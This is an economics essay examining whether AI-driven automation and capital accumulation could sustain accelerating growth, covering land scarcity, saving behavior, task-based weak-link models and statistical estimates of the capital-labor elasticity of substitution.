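Scarce land makes long-run growth depend on improving technology, whereas an AK economy can grow without it. If technology stopped improving, growth would eventually end, but not soon. In an economy that saves 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, suppose machines initially produce output worth their full cost every year. The capital stock would have to grow about 100 trillion-fold before wear caught up with investment. If the machines initially produced only 30 percent of their cost each year, a 3,300-fold increase would be enough.

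The economy may also take a long time to approach the 20 percent rate. If machine productivity starts at 0.3 and technology improves by 1 percent a year, output growth would begin at 3.4 percent and take almost 70 years to reach 8 percent. In the first decades of full automation, growth would depend much more on the machines' productivity than on land's small share of income.

Hanson assumes stronger diminishing returns, equivalent to a land share of 23 percent. Growth in the model is 4.3 percent a year before machines replace people and 45 percent afterwards. Most of that increase comes from the assumption that computer prices halve every two years. If computer prices were constant, the same equations would give 2.9 percent before and 4.3 percent after. With a large land share, growth may therefore accelerate little unless machines keep getting cheaper.

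These results require an elasticity of substitution of one between land and the other inputs. If land is a gross complement, output has a ceiling, and growth ends unless people find ways to get more from each unit of land, energy and materials. With a 5 percent land share, unlimited capital could raise output twentyfold if the elasticity is 0.5, but could barely double it if the elasticity is 0.2. The small share of income that goes to natural resources is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the limit is far away.

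Trammell and Korinek give other reasons for thinking that it is. The resource share isn't noticeably rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so with enough energy people could extract more of them. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below one over short periods but rise considerably over longer ones.

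This is a good case that resources allow a large expansion, but a fast-growing economy could reach their limits quickly. If energy use grew by 20 percent a year along with output, it would increase 5,000-fold in 47 years, compared with 430 years at 2 percent. A fast-growing economy would also have less time to develop substitutes.

Scarce land also means that more machines of the same quality can lower the wage, because people and machines compete for the land. This can't happen in a model with only capital and labor. Suppose machines are perfect substitutes for people, technology is fixed and land's share is 5 percent. Ten times as many machines would then lower the wage by about 11 percent in the long run, and a million times as many would halve it. With a land share of 20 percent, a tenfold increase would lower it by 37 percent.

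Technical progress can offset this loss. If it makes people and machines more productive at the same rate, wages stay level in the long run. If it improves only machines, wages rise when ᾱ is greater than the substitution parameter ρ. With a land share of 5 percent, this condition holds when the elasticity of substitution is below 20, so wages fail to rise only if machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people.

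The outcome is worse for workers when land is a gross complement. In a model by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, wages stagnate while land is plentiful and fall toward zero once it is scarce, and landowners end up with almost all income. Hanson compares such an economy to a Malthusian one because machine workers multiply until each earns very little. Human wages could then fall below what people need to live on, though people who kept their share of the capital stock could still become much richer.

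### Whether people would save enough

All these calculations assume a constant saving rate. If people saved less as they became richer, investment might no longer keep up with wear. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machine productivity, A, keeps rising, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating.

Saving pays more when machines are more productive. After wear, a saver earns A − d a year. Let δ be the rate at which people discount later consumption, and let η measure how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. A saver who plans ahead then chooses a path on which consumption grows at the rate

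(A − d − δ)/η

A high η slows this growth, because people who expect to be rich are less willing to give up consumption now. But η only divides the growth rate and is constant, so if A rises without limit, consumption growth does too, and output has to accelerate to support it. Under these assumptions, the saving rate settles near 1/η when η is above one, which is about half of output if η is 2 and about a tenth if η is 10.

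Latham-Proença gives an example using numbers from a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. With a constant machine productivity of 0.5, depreciation of 10 percent, δ at 4 percent and η at 2, output grows by 18 percent a year and people invest 56 percent of it. Fast growth depends on the high investment share as much as on the machines, since the same economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year at a saving rate of 25 percent.

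The argument depends on η staying below some limit. If people became satiated, η could rise indefinitely with consumption, and they might save too little for growth to accelerate. For example, the value of another dollar might halve with every extra $50,000 of yearly consumption, rather than with every given percentage increase. Consumption would then eventually grow only as fast as A, or 2 percent a year if machines improved by 2 percent a year. Nobody has observed how people save at incomes hundreds of times higher than today's, so this is hard to rule out.

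In Ray and Mookherjee's model, growth without technical progress requires only one group of households patient enough to keep investing at the return that self-replicating machines offer. Automation may also move income toward people who save more, since those who live mainly on capital income currently save a larger share of their income than those who live on wages. But in overlapping-generations models where young workers do all the saving and retirees spend their wealth, better robots can reduce wages, and therefore investment and eventually output.

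## Theory: growth when some tasks still need people

If machines took over most tasks but a few essential ones still needed people, those few could limit total output. Adding capital would then have diminishing returns again, however good the machines were at everything else. For this reason, many growth economists doubt that AI will soon make capital accumulation sufficient for growth.

The objection goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand. Farming dominated many preindustrial economies and now accounts for 1 to 2 percent of US output, according to Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work*, so a further leap in farm productivity would add little to total output. In the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, powered looms made cloth cheap and the British textile industry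 grew in importance. Which pattern AI follows depends largely on the task elasticity, σ_T, which measures how easily more output from one task can make up for less of another. When σ_T is below one, tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones are weak links that limit total output.

### An economy made of tasks

In 1998 Joseph Zeira published a model in which machines take over production one task at a time. In its simplest form σ_T is one, and the production function is Cobb-Douglas, with capital's exponent equal to b, the share of tasks that are automated. Raising b from one third to two thirds doubles capital's share of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, it also doubles long-run growth in output per worker, from 1.5 to 3 percent. Two centuries of automation should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share, but both were roughly stable in the United States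 for most of the twentieth century.

Aghion and colleagues change the model by setting σ_T below one. Let X be the amount of a task that the economy performs, and let ρ_T = (σ_T − 1)/σ_T, which is now negative. Output is

Y = [average of X^ρ_T over all tasks]^(1/ρ_T)

Because ρ_T is negative, a task with little output adds a large number to the average and lowers Y. A task with unlimited output adds zero, so it no longer limits Y, but it can't make up for low output in other tasks.

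One unit of capital does one unit of any automated task, and one worker does one unit of any other task. Each automated task gets K/b units of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − b) workers, so

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ_T + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ_T]^(1/ρ_T)

This is a CES function of capital and labor, with weights that depend on b. When σ_T is 0.5 it simplifies to

Y = 1/(b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

The table uses this formula for an economy with one unit of labor and nine units of capital.

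| Automated share of tasks | Output | Output with 100 times the capital | Output with unlimited capital | Capital's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 8 | 15.8 | 16 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 92 | 100 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10 | 901 | no ceiling | 90% | 1.0 |

*Author's own arithmetic, with σ_T = 0.5. The income share and the wage are for the original capital stock.*

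More automation raises the ceiling on output, but only full automation removes it. Going from 90 to 100 percent automation makes no difference with the original capital stock and starts to matter only when capital accumulates.

For any fixed b, the capital–labor elasticity σ equals σ_T, so automating more tasks does not by itself push σ above one. But firms automate more tasks when capital gets cheaper, which makes σ larger than σ_T when b can change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, therefore treat estimates of σ as upper bounds on σ_T, which they set to 0.3.

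### Why automation makes labor more productive

In this model, automation works like having more workers and less capital, even though it makes machines useful for more things. Rearranging the production function gives a standard CES function in which automation multiplies the number of workers by (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ_T)) and the capital stock by b^(−1/(1 − σ_T)). As b rises, the first multiplier goes up and the second goes down. Aghion and colleagues therefore describe automation as labor-augmenting and capital-depleting, which surprised them.

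With σ_T at 0.5, raising b from 50 to 75 percent quadruples the multiplier on labor, from 4 to 16, and cuts the multiplier on capital from 4 to about 1.8. The same workers now do half as many tasks, so each task has twice as many people, and fewer tasks hold output back. The same machines have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less capital. If σ_T were above one, both changes would reverse, because the gain from using capital in more tasks would outweigh the loss from having less of it in each.

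This gives labor-augmenting technology, the standard explanation of steady growth, a more believable mechanism. Taken literally, the standard model has workers doing the same things ever faster with unchanged machines. In the task model, people's work becomes more valuable because machines do the other tasks, even if people don't get better at anything. Trammell, in a review of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, said the model deserves a place in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory.

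Automation raises output only while each automated task has more capital than each human task has workers, or K/b > L/(1 − b). Otherwise, automating another task would move work from labor, the more plentiful input, to capital, the scarcer one. In the table, this condition holds until b reaches 90 percent.

### Almost full automation with a stable labor share

Suppose people automate a fixed fraction f of the tasks that humans still do each year. The automated share b then approaches 100 percent without reaching it. The multiplier on labor grows at rate f/(1 − σ_T), and if capital can keep up, output eventually grows at that rate too.

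Capital's share of income settles at a level that depends on how much capital people accumulate relative to output. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, where the multiplier on labor grows by 2 percent a year, capital's share rises from zero and levels off at about one third. Workers end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of income, because machines make the automated tasks so cheap that spending on them stays limited even as their number grows.

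The next table shows how this outcome depends on the pace of automation.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth of output | Long-run share of income going to capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | 33% |
| 2% | 4% a year | 43% |
| 4% | 8% a year | 62% |
| 8% or more | 16% a year | 100% |

*Author's own arithmetic, with σ_T = 0.5, a saving rate of 21 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and machine productivity of 1.*

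The first row looks much like the last century of US growth. After 300 years, people would do about 5 percent of the tasks but still earn around 70 percent of income. Trammell's review calls this a powerful argument that AI will bring "more of the same" for the foreseeable future. The model also lets capital's share rise over time while capital and labor remain gross complements, which is hard to explain with an ordinary CES function.

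But this balance requires automation to be the only kind of technical change, and machines also improve at tasks they already do, as when the combine harvester replaced the tractor-drawn reaper. With σ_T below one, better machines lower capital's share, and growth is then steady only if this exactly offsets the effect of further automation. Aghion and colleagues admit that an exact offset looks unlikely, though they cite work in which economic incentives produce something close to it.

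A stable capital share doesn't guarantee stable growth either. In another of their simulations, general technology improves by 2 percent a year and automation slows at the rate that keeps capital's share constant. Output growth still accelerates for 150 years, because capital, which grows with output, does a larger share of the tasks. A constant labor share in the data is therefore weak evidence that growth won't accelerate.

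### When automation outruns capital

The last row of the table is an AK economy, in which output is proportional to capital, even though people always have some tasks left. Aghion and colleagues mention this case in a footnote and credit it to Pascual Restrepo. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, machines become the scarce input. Capital's share then approaches 100 percent, and growth is limited by how fast machines can multiply.

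That happens when f exceeds (1 − σ_T) times sA − d, the growth rate of an AK economy. In the example, sA − d is 16 percent, so the threshold is 8 percent of the remaining tasks a year. In another review of the chapter, Seth Benzell objected to its constant saving rate. The saving rate matters here because less saving makes an AK economy easier to reach but slower-growing. At a saving rate of 15 percent, the threshold would be 5 percent and the growth rate 10 percent. With the original saving rate but machine productivity of 0.3, the AK economy would grow by only 1.3 percent a year.

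Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study a more abrupt version. They ask what happens once b exceeds K/(K + L), which is the point where each automated task has no more capital than each human task has workers. Firms then have no reason to put machines on every task that machines can do. They use people for some of the automated tasks as well, and output becomes

Y = A(K + L)

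One more machine now does the same job as one more worker, so capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin. This holds for any σ_T above zero, because the threshold depends only on the amounts of capital and labor. Economists could therefore accurately estimate σ to be well below one and still not foresee the change.

Wages can fall sharply near this threshold because people are no longer scarce enough to earn more than the machines that could replace them. In the first table, the wage rises from 3.2 to a peak of about 4.3 when machines do roughly 68 percent of the tasks, then drops to 1.0 at 90 percent. In an example by Korinek and Suh with ten units of capital per worker and σ_T at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines do about four fifths of the tasks, then fall by about 85 percent.

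The change can be temporary, because K/(K + L) rises as capital accumulates. If automation stopped at 90 percent in the first table, any further investment would make labor scarce again, and wages would recover as output moved toward its ceiling of 100. Returns to capital keep from diminishing only if the share of tasks that need people shrinks at least as fast as the ratio of capital to labor grows. If capital grew by 20 percent a year, that share would have to halve about every four years. A burst of automation that left some tasks impossible to automate could therefore cause fast growth and low wages for a while, but capital accumulation alone would not sustain growth in the long run.

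### What unlimited productivity is worth

The weak-link argument is easiest to see in an extreme case. Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Let x be the share of GDP that people now spend on those tasks. Since ρ_T is negative, unlimited output of a task contributes zero to the CES sum, so a fraction 1 − x of the sum remains. Output is this sum raised to the power 1/ρ_T, so it rises by a factor of

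[1/(1 − x)]^(σ_T/(1 − σ_T))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ_T is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ_T is 0.3. Half of all human work earns about a third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti put the gain from making that half infinitely productive at 18 percent if σ_T is 0.3 (the exact formula gives 19 percent). GDP would more than triple if σ_T were 0.75, and the gain would have no limit if σ_T were 1.

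Computers fit the general pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones writes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

Jones and Tonetti present these results as warm-up exercises and say that the formula assumes nothing else changes. This assumption matters, but it is easy to leave out when quoting the small percentages. If machines did half of all human work for free, the people who used to do it would presumably look for something else to do. Owners would also invest some of the extra output.

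Suppose spending is split equally among the tasks that machines take over, the tasks that people still do, and the tasks that capital already does. If all displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks and are as good at them as the workers already there, labor in each of those tasks doubles. If capital then grows in proportion to output, the tasks that capital already does stop being a bottleneck as well.

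| What adjusts | Gain in output, σ_T = 0.3 | Gain in output, σ_T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 50% |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | 48% | 100% |
| Workers move and capital grows with output | 170% | 300% |

*Author's own arithmetic. Machines do half of today's human work with unlimited productivity.*

The first adjustment more than doubles the gain at σ_T = 0.3, and the two together raise it about ninefold. Neither adjustment requires a further advance in AI or a higher elasticity. The full model in Jones and Tonetti's simulations lets workers move and capital accumulate, so the objection applies to the warm-up figures but not to their dynamic results.

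It is uncertain how many displaced workers could switch to other tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes unemployment in its task model because, for example, a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI assumes that half of displaced remote workers switch. He estimates that 34 percent of US job tasks can be done remotely. On that assumption about switching, automating them would roughly double GDP if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work is 0.5. Without any switching, the same formula gives a gain of only about 50 percent.

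Barnett considers an elasticity of 10 more likely, which would make GDP grow more than tenfold. One reason is that US output fell by only about 9 percent in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers went remote and millions of others stopped working. This is indirect evidence at best. Most of the remote workers did the same tasks from home, which doesn't show that remote work can replace in-person work such as plumbing. Barnett acknowledges that the modest fall might only mean that many tasks could already be done remotely.

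The static formula also holds fixed the list of tasks that machines can do. If software were free and unlimited, people would use it for much more than the programs they buy today, including to control machines that now need an operator. If cheap software helps to automate other tasks, its present share of GDP understates its value. The formula does not give the size of this effect, which depends on whether a lack of software is what keeps those tasks from being automated.

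### Large gains that still come to an end

Moving displaced workers to the remaining tasks raises output by a larger factor as more tasks are automated. Suppose people initially do every task, and machines with unlimited productivity then take over 95 percent of them. If the displaced workers do nothing, output rises 3.6-fold at σ_T = 0.3. If they all move to the remaining 5 percent of tasks, each of those tasks has 20 times as many workers, which multiplies output by another 20.

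| Tasks automated | Output if displaced workers do nothing | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

*Author's own arithmetic, with σ_T = 0.3. Output is a multiple of its level before automation.*

The right-hand column is the multiplier on labor from the task model. In their discussion of the long run, Jones and Tonetti quote the smaller figure for 95 percent, 20^(σ_T/(1 − σ_T)). But the labor-augmenting term in their production function implies the larger figure when people are equally good at every task.

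If output rose 72-fold over 50 years, it would grow about 9 percent a year, compared with 2.6 percent for the 3.6-fold gain. Wages would also rise 72-fold, because nearly all income would go to the people doing the last 5 percent of the tasks. So even with permanent weak links, growth could be very fast for decades, and workers would do well.

These gains are in the level of output, though. Once machines have removed every weak link they can, more machines add nothing. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5 percent a year. An economy with full automation and machines that are productive enough would keep growing from capital accumulation alone. The two economies can look alike for a long time because both grow quickly while automation is under way.

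### Work that may stay human

Whether some tasks will always need people is a separate question from how much those tasks would hold back growth. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. The reasons differ. Rewiring is hard for today's robots, whereas a robot that played tennis perfectly might attract no spectators.

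Machines may remain worse than people at some work, especially physical work in places not designed for robots. Dexterity and vision evolved over millions of years, and they are harder to automate than arithmetic, even though people find arithmetic difficult. If the obstacle is technical, better robots can remove it, so these tasks could be weak links for decades without being permanent ones.

A preference for human service could last longer, because no improvement in machines would satisfy it. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sports, the arts and religious services as work where customers may still want a person. They point out that horses and sailboats lost most of their economic role to engines, yet total spending on them has not approached zero. Societies may also reserve some decisions for people. Korinek and Suh call the work of priests and judges "nostalgic jobs" and show that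 enough of these jobs could keep labor scarce and wages rising even after machines can do everything. Overseeing AI could be another such job, with people making the final judgment about what AI systems should value.

A preference for human kindergarten teachers wouldn't slow a robot factory. The stock of machines could keep growing exponentially while families competed for the same teachers, as in the earlier case where machines reproduce themselves but consumer goods need people.

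Restrepo (2025) draws a related distinction between bottleneck work, which the economy needs for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. If computing power can do all economically valuable work, Restrepo argues, an expanding economy automates all the bottlenecks and may leave some supplementary work to people. Output becomes linear in computing power and labor, and labor's share of income goes to zero. People could still work as musicians and priests while capital drives growth. But this result depends on the assumption that machines can do the bottleneck work, which proponents of the weak-link argument question.

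Technology also creates work. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, research automates old tasks and invents new ones that people do at first. If automation and task creation keep pace, b, growth and the labor share all stay constant. This is a natural reading of history, since jobs such as repairing computers and entering data in spreadsheets didn't exist a century ago.

But new jobs may consist of old tasks. Korinek and Suh break jobs into very small pieces that correspond to basic functions of the brain. By that standard, writing instructions for an AI model is a new occupation made up of old activities, such as defining a goal, drafting a text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If machines could do each piece and combine them, they could do the new job as soon as it appeared. Jones and Tonetti similarly treat new jobs as new procedures for tasks that have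 always existed. They add that when tasks are complements, an additional essential task can lower output because it is another potential weak link.

New tasks therefore protect labor's role only if they need abilities that machines lack. In the past they usually did, but earlier machines lacked most human abilities. Korinek, Jones and colleagues leave the number of new human tasks per automated task as a parameter in their model, which seems right given how little is known about it.

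### Whether machines can reach the last tasks

Korinek and Suh compare two views of how far automation can go. In one, the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, so machines can do ever more complex tasks but never all of them. If enough of the work consists of very complex tasks, wages can rise forever. In the other view, complexity has an upper limit because the human brain has finite computing capacity. Machines whose abilities keep growing must then pass that limit, so b reaches 100 percent in finite time.

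The brain's finiteness is a good reason to think that no task is beyond machines in principle. It is weaker evidence about when machines will be able to do a given task, since the task may need data or a body as well as computing power. It also has no bearing on tasks that customers specifically want a human to do.

The economic reply to the weak-link argument is that as machines make everything else cheap, spending shifts toward the bottlenecks, the tasks that still need people. Wages then rise, which makes it more rewarding to automate those tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model by Jones and Tonetti leaves out part of this effect. In the model, higher wages lead firms to automate more tasks, but research produces one general stock of ideas that improves productivity across all tasks, and nobody can direct it at a particular bottleneck.

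The argument is persuasive for tasks that are hard but possible to automate, and less so for tasks machines can't do at any price. Jones and Tonetti allow for the second kind and describe three long-run possibilities. If machines have some positive productivity at every task, rising wages eventually make full automation worthwhile, and growth explodes if the machines also keep improving. If machines can't do a fixed set of tasks, say 5 percent, growth ends up at the pace of human improvement. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without reaching it, and growth ranges from steady to explosive in different examples.

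Coey has two further objections. First, AI already works somewhat like a digital worker in software engineering, so a model could include a stock of digital labor that grows with investment. This would directly ease the labor shortage for the tasks that digital workers can do. Second, the model treats people and capital as perfect substitutes within each task, so better machines don't make people more productive at the tasks that still need them. But a doctor with an AI assistant may see more patients. If tools raise human productivity on the remaining tasks, growth won't fall to the rate at which unaided people improve. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

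Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) goes further and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. The first table supports this. At 90 percent automation, σ_T limits what capital can do, but at 100 percent no human task is left to limit it. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to do whatever physical work growth requires around 2030, partly because the length of task that AI systems can complete has risen so quickly. But measurements of task length mostly cover computer work, so they are weak evidence of how fast robots will learn physical jobs such as rewiring old buildings. Bayesian Investor largely shares Jones and Tonetti's theory and disagrees with them mainly about how soon general-purpose robots will arrive.

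### Processes that machines can't speed up

Even with full automation, some tasks would remain hard to improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient they can get. Aghion and colleagues call this another form of Baumol's problem. If output needs both computation and energy, it will depend mostly on the one that is harder to improve, even if both are fully automated.

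This limit has different consequences from a shortage of people. If machines can build and run power plants, an economy can double its energy supply by doubling the number of plants, even if the new plants are no better than the old ones. Returns to capital don't diminish as long as sites and fuel are available. A task that machines can do but can't improve therefore limits machine productivity, A. This can prevent the accelerating growth of the Type I case, where A rises forever, but the economy can still grow at the constant rate sA − d.

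Suppose machines do every task, A is 0.3, people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 2.5 percent a year. If AI makes machines infinitely productive at half the tasks and no better at the others, owners can move all their capital to the half that remains slow. With σ_T at 0.5, A rises fourfold to 1.2 and growth rises to 25 percent a year. Growth stays at that rate because the slow tasks prevent A from rising further. If the slow tasks needed people, the same improvement would raise output once and leave the long-run growth rate unchanged.

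## Statistical estimates of how easily capital replaces labor

How much weak links limit growth depends on the task elasticity, σ_T, but official statistics don't record how much of each task an economy performs. For more than half a century, economists have estimated the capital–labor elasticity, σ, from official data on wages, the cost of capital, and how much labor and capital firms use. Most of these estimates are below one, which means that adding more of today's equipment would soon stop raising output much, but their implications for AI are less clear.

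### How economists estimate σ

When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, firms use more capital per worker, and the size of this response gives σ. Researchers measure it by comparing firms, industries or countries that face different prices, or by following one economy over time. The main difficulty is that new technology also changes how much capital firms use. With a CES production function and competitive firms,

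growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (1 − σ) × g

where w is the wage, r is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, and g is how much faster technology raises the productivity of labor than that of capital. Nobody observes g.

*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that in the US private sector between 1987 and 2021, capital per unit of labor grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year, and wages grew by 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. If σ is 0.5, g must have been 2.5 percent a year. If g was zero, σ must be about 1.9. Both explanations fit these averages equally well. In the 1970s, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, and separately Sato, showed that researchers cannot determine both σ and g from such data without further assumptions.

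Many studies assume that g follows a smooth trend. Their estimates of σ then come from ups and downs around that trend, so they mostly reflect how firms respond within a few years. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman tested several methods on simulated data. The most reliable one estimated a normalized production function together with firms' demand for both capital and labor.

### Most estimates are below one

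*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The mean is 0.9 when each study counts equally, close to the common assumption that σ is one, but correcting for publication bias lowers it to 0.5. A sign of this bias is that the less precise estimates tend to be larger. When the margin of error is wide, only a large estimate is statistically significant, so if researchers and journals favor significant results, imprecise studies get published mainly when their estimates are too high.

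Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to the methods they consider best, which lowers the figure to 0.3, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.6. Two preferences are enough to reach 0.3: comparing industries instead of countries, and using information on firms' demand for capital, not only for labor. Of the two corrected figures, Young cites 0.5, while Jones and Tonetti cite 0.3, which depends more on judgments about method.

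The preference for industry data may also make 0.3 too low for a whole economy, because estimates from within industries leave out shifts in spending between them. When wages rise, products that take a lot of labor become more expensive, and buyers switch to products that take more capital. The economy then uses more capital per worker even if no industry changes how it produces anything.

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) calculate an aggregate elasticity for manufacturing that combines substitution inside each plant with shifts of production between plants. The shifts matter more when plants differ more in how much capital they use. With illustrative values of 0.4 for the elasticity inside plants, 4 for the elasticity with which buyers switch between plants, and a 5 percent weight on switching, the aggregate elasticity is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 4, or 0.58.

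Oberfield and Raval find that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) in US manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7. They estimate the plant-level elasticities from the Census of Manufactures for 1987 to 2007. Because the method compares plants at a single point in time, it doesn't need an assumption about how technology changed. The estimate covers only manufacturing, though, and most people work in services.

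Young uses yearly growth rates for 61 US industries from 1987 to 2021 and estimates a σ of around one half. To separate σ from g, Young assumes that random changes in the productivity of different inputs are unrelated. The results change little when Young relaxes this assumption near the original estimates, but Young says that trusting the precise numbers still requires "restrictive articles of faith."

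If σ is 0.5, Young's averages imply that capital became about 0.9 percent less productive each year. In the task model, this can happen even as computers improve enormously, because automation spreads capital over more tasks and leaves less for each one. If neither capital nor labor became less productive, σ would have to be above 1.38. Statisticians may also have underestimated productivity growth, but with σ at 0.5, true growth from 2004 to 2021 would have to be 1.2 percent a year instead of the measured 0.3, which Young considers implausible.

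*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar σ of 0.54, using data from nine industries in 12 countries. It compares average changes in prices and cost shares over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, which smooths out short-term adjustment. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the US economy and consider values between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible.

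The last column of the table shows how much output could rise if people accumulated unlimited capital but nothing else changed.

| Source of estimate | σ | Highest possible output, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected mean | 0.9 | 38 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 0.3 | 1.2 |
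| Knoblach and colleagues, US studies | 0.45–0.87 | 1.4–15 |
| Oberfield and Raval, US manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | 1.5–2.6 |
| Young, 61 US industries | about 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, 12 countries | 0.54 | 1.6 |

*The last column is the author's own arithmetic from the normalized CES formula, with capital's initial share of income at one third and each σ applied to the whole economy.*

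An error of a few tenths in σ matters little when σ is around 0.4 but a great deal when σ is close to one. Still, none of these values would let capital accumulation sustain growth with present technology.

### The dispute over values above one

In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25. They were trying to explain why labor's share of income had fallen in many countries since the early 1980s, a period in which equipment had also become cheaper. Cheaper capital lowers the labor share if σ is above one and raises it if σ is below one, and their comparison of countries suggested that σ is above one.

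Andrew Glover and Jacob Short used similar data and argued that omitted variables had pushed that estimate up; their own estimates are below one. Gechert and colleagues also find that comparisons between countries tend to give higher estimates than comparisons between industries. In the 2014 version of their paper, Oberfield and Raval conclude that changes in wages and capital costs alone can't explain the fall in labor's share in US manufacturing. Automation, offshoring and growing market power could lower that share even if σ is well below one.

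Even a σ of 1.25 would not be enough for capital alone to sustain growth. In the earlier example, where capital is worth three years of output and people save 25 percent, machine productivity would also have to rise almost 150-fold.

Thomas Piketty proposed a still higher range for σ, 1.3 to 1.6, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, based on historical wealth data he assembled with Gabriel Zucman. In Piketty's account, the rich save more and earn higher returns, so their capital keeps growing. If σ is above one, returns fall slowly enough that capital's share of income also rises, and inequality keeps increasing.

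Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about how easily capital replaced labor in the past. They say his only evidence for easy substitution comes from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since. With σ below one, capital's share of income should have risen when capital was scarce, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel note that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, which could have held down its income. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, accounted for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods, and found that capital and its income share moved in opposite directions. Excluding housing matters because it provides a place to live without replacing workers.

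Other evidence supports Trammell and Patel. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input.

Their argument from steady growth is weaker. They reason that if capital could easily replace labor, better technology would already have made growth accelerate, whereas frontier economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. But even with σ at 1.5, today's machines would be far too unproductive to sustain growth by themselves. Steady growth is therefore evidence against a very high σ. It doesn't rule out the values Piketty proposed, and the direct estimates are better evidence against those.

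### Estimates for software and computers

Very few estimates are specific to AI. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) report in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* that no direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labor exist for Latin America, so they simulate two values, 0.8 and 1.5. In their simulations, cheaper AI increases formal employment at 0.8 and reduces it at 1.5.

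The studies most relevant to AI are those of software and computers, but they disagree. Bontadini and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.82 between information and communication technology (ICT), including software, and all other inputs. For software alone, the figure is 0.39. In *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, Jerbashian (2024) groups ICT equipment with intellectual property, such as software and research, and estimates an elasticity of 1.19 between this group and labor in nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, compared with 0.75 for other capital. The same method gives 1.71 for the United States, but that estimate uses only 24 yearly observations and is sensitive to the starting values of the calculation.

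The two studies may disagree partly because they compare different things. Bontadini and colleagues exclude the industry that produces software, and they compare software with both labor and other equipment. Jerbashian's capital category also includes research and organizational know-how. The difference affects the models' predictions. In a simulation by Bontadini and colleagues, ICT's share of costs falls to zero within 30 years if its price drops by 10 percent a year. In Jerbashian's model, progress and investment in ICT and intellectual property explain almost all of the decline in labor's share.

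Jerbashian also uses the separate elasticities to calculate one for capital as a whole. It was above one in the 2024 draft but is below one, and rising over time, in the published version (Jerbashian 2026). Software and computers may well be easier to substitute for labor than older equipment, but an estimate this sensitive to the details of the model is weak evidence that the overall σ is near one.

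The data in both studies end before generative AI came into wide use. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, September 2025) still found little data that could show significant trends from the newest AI tools. More data may not be enough, because national accounts often record AI as a cloud service that firms buy, not as capital they use.

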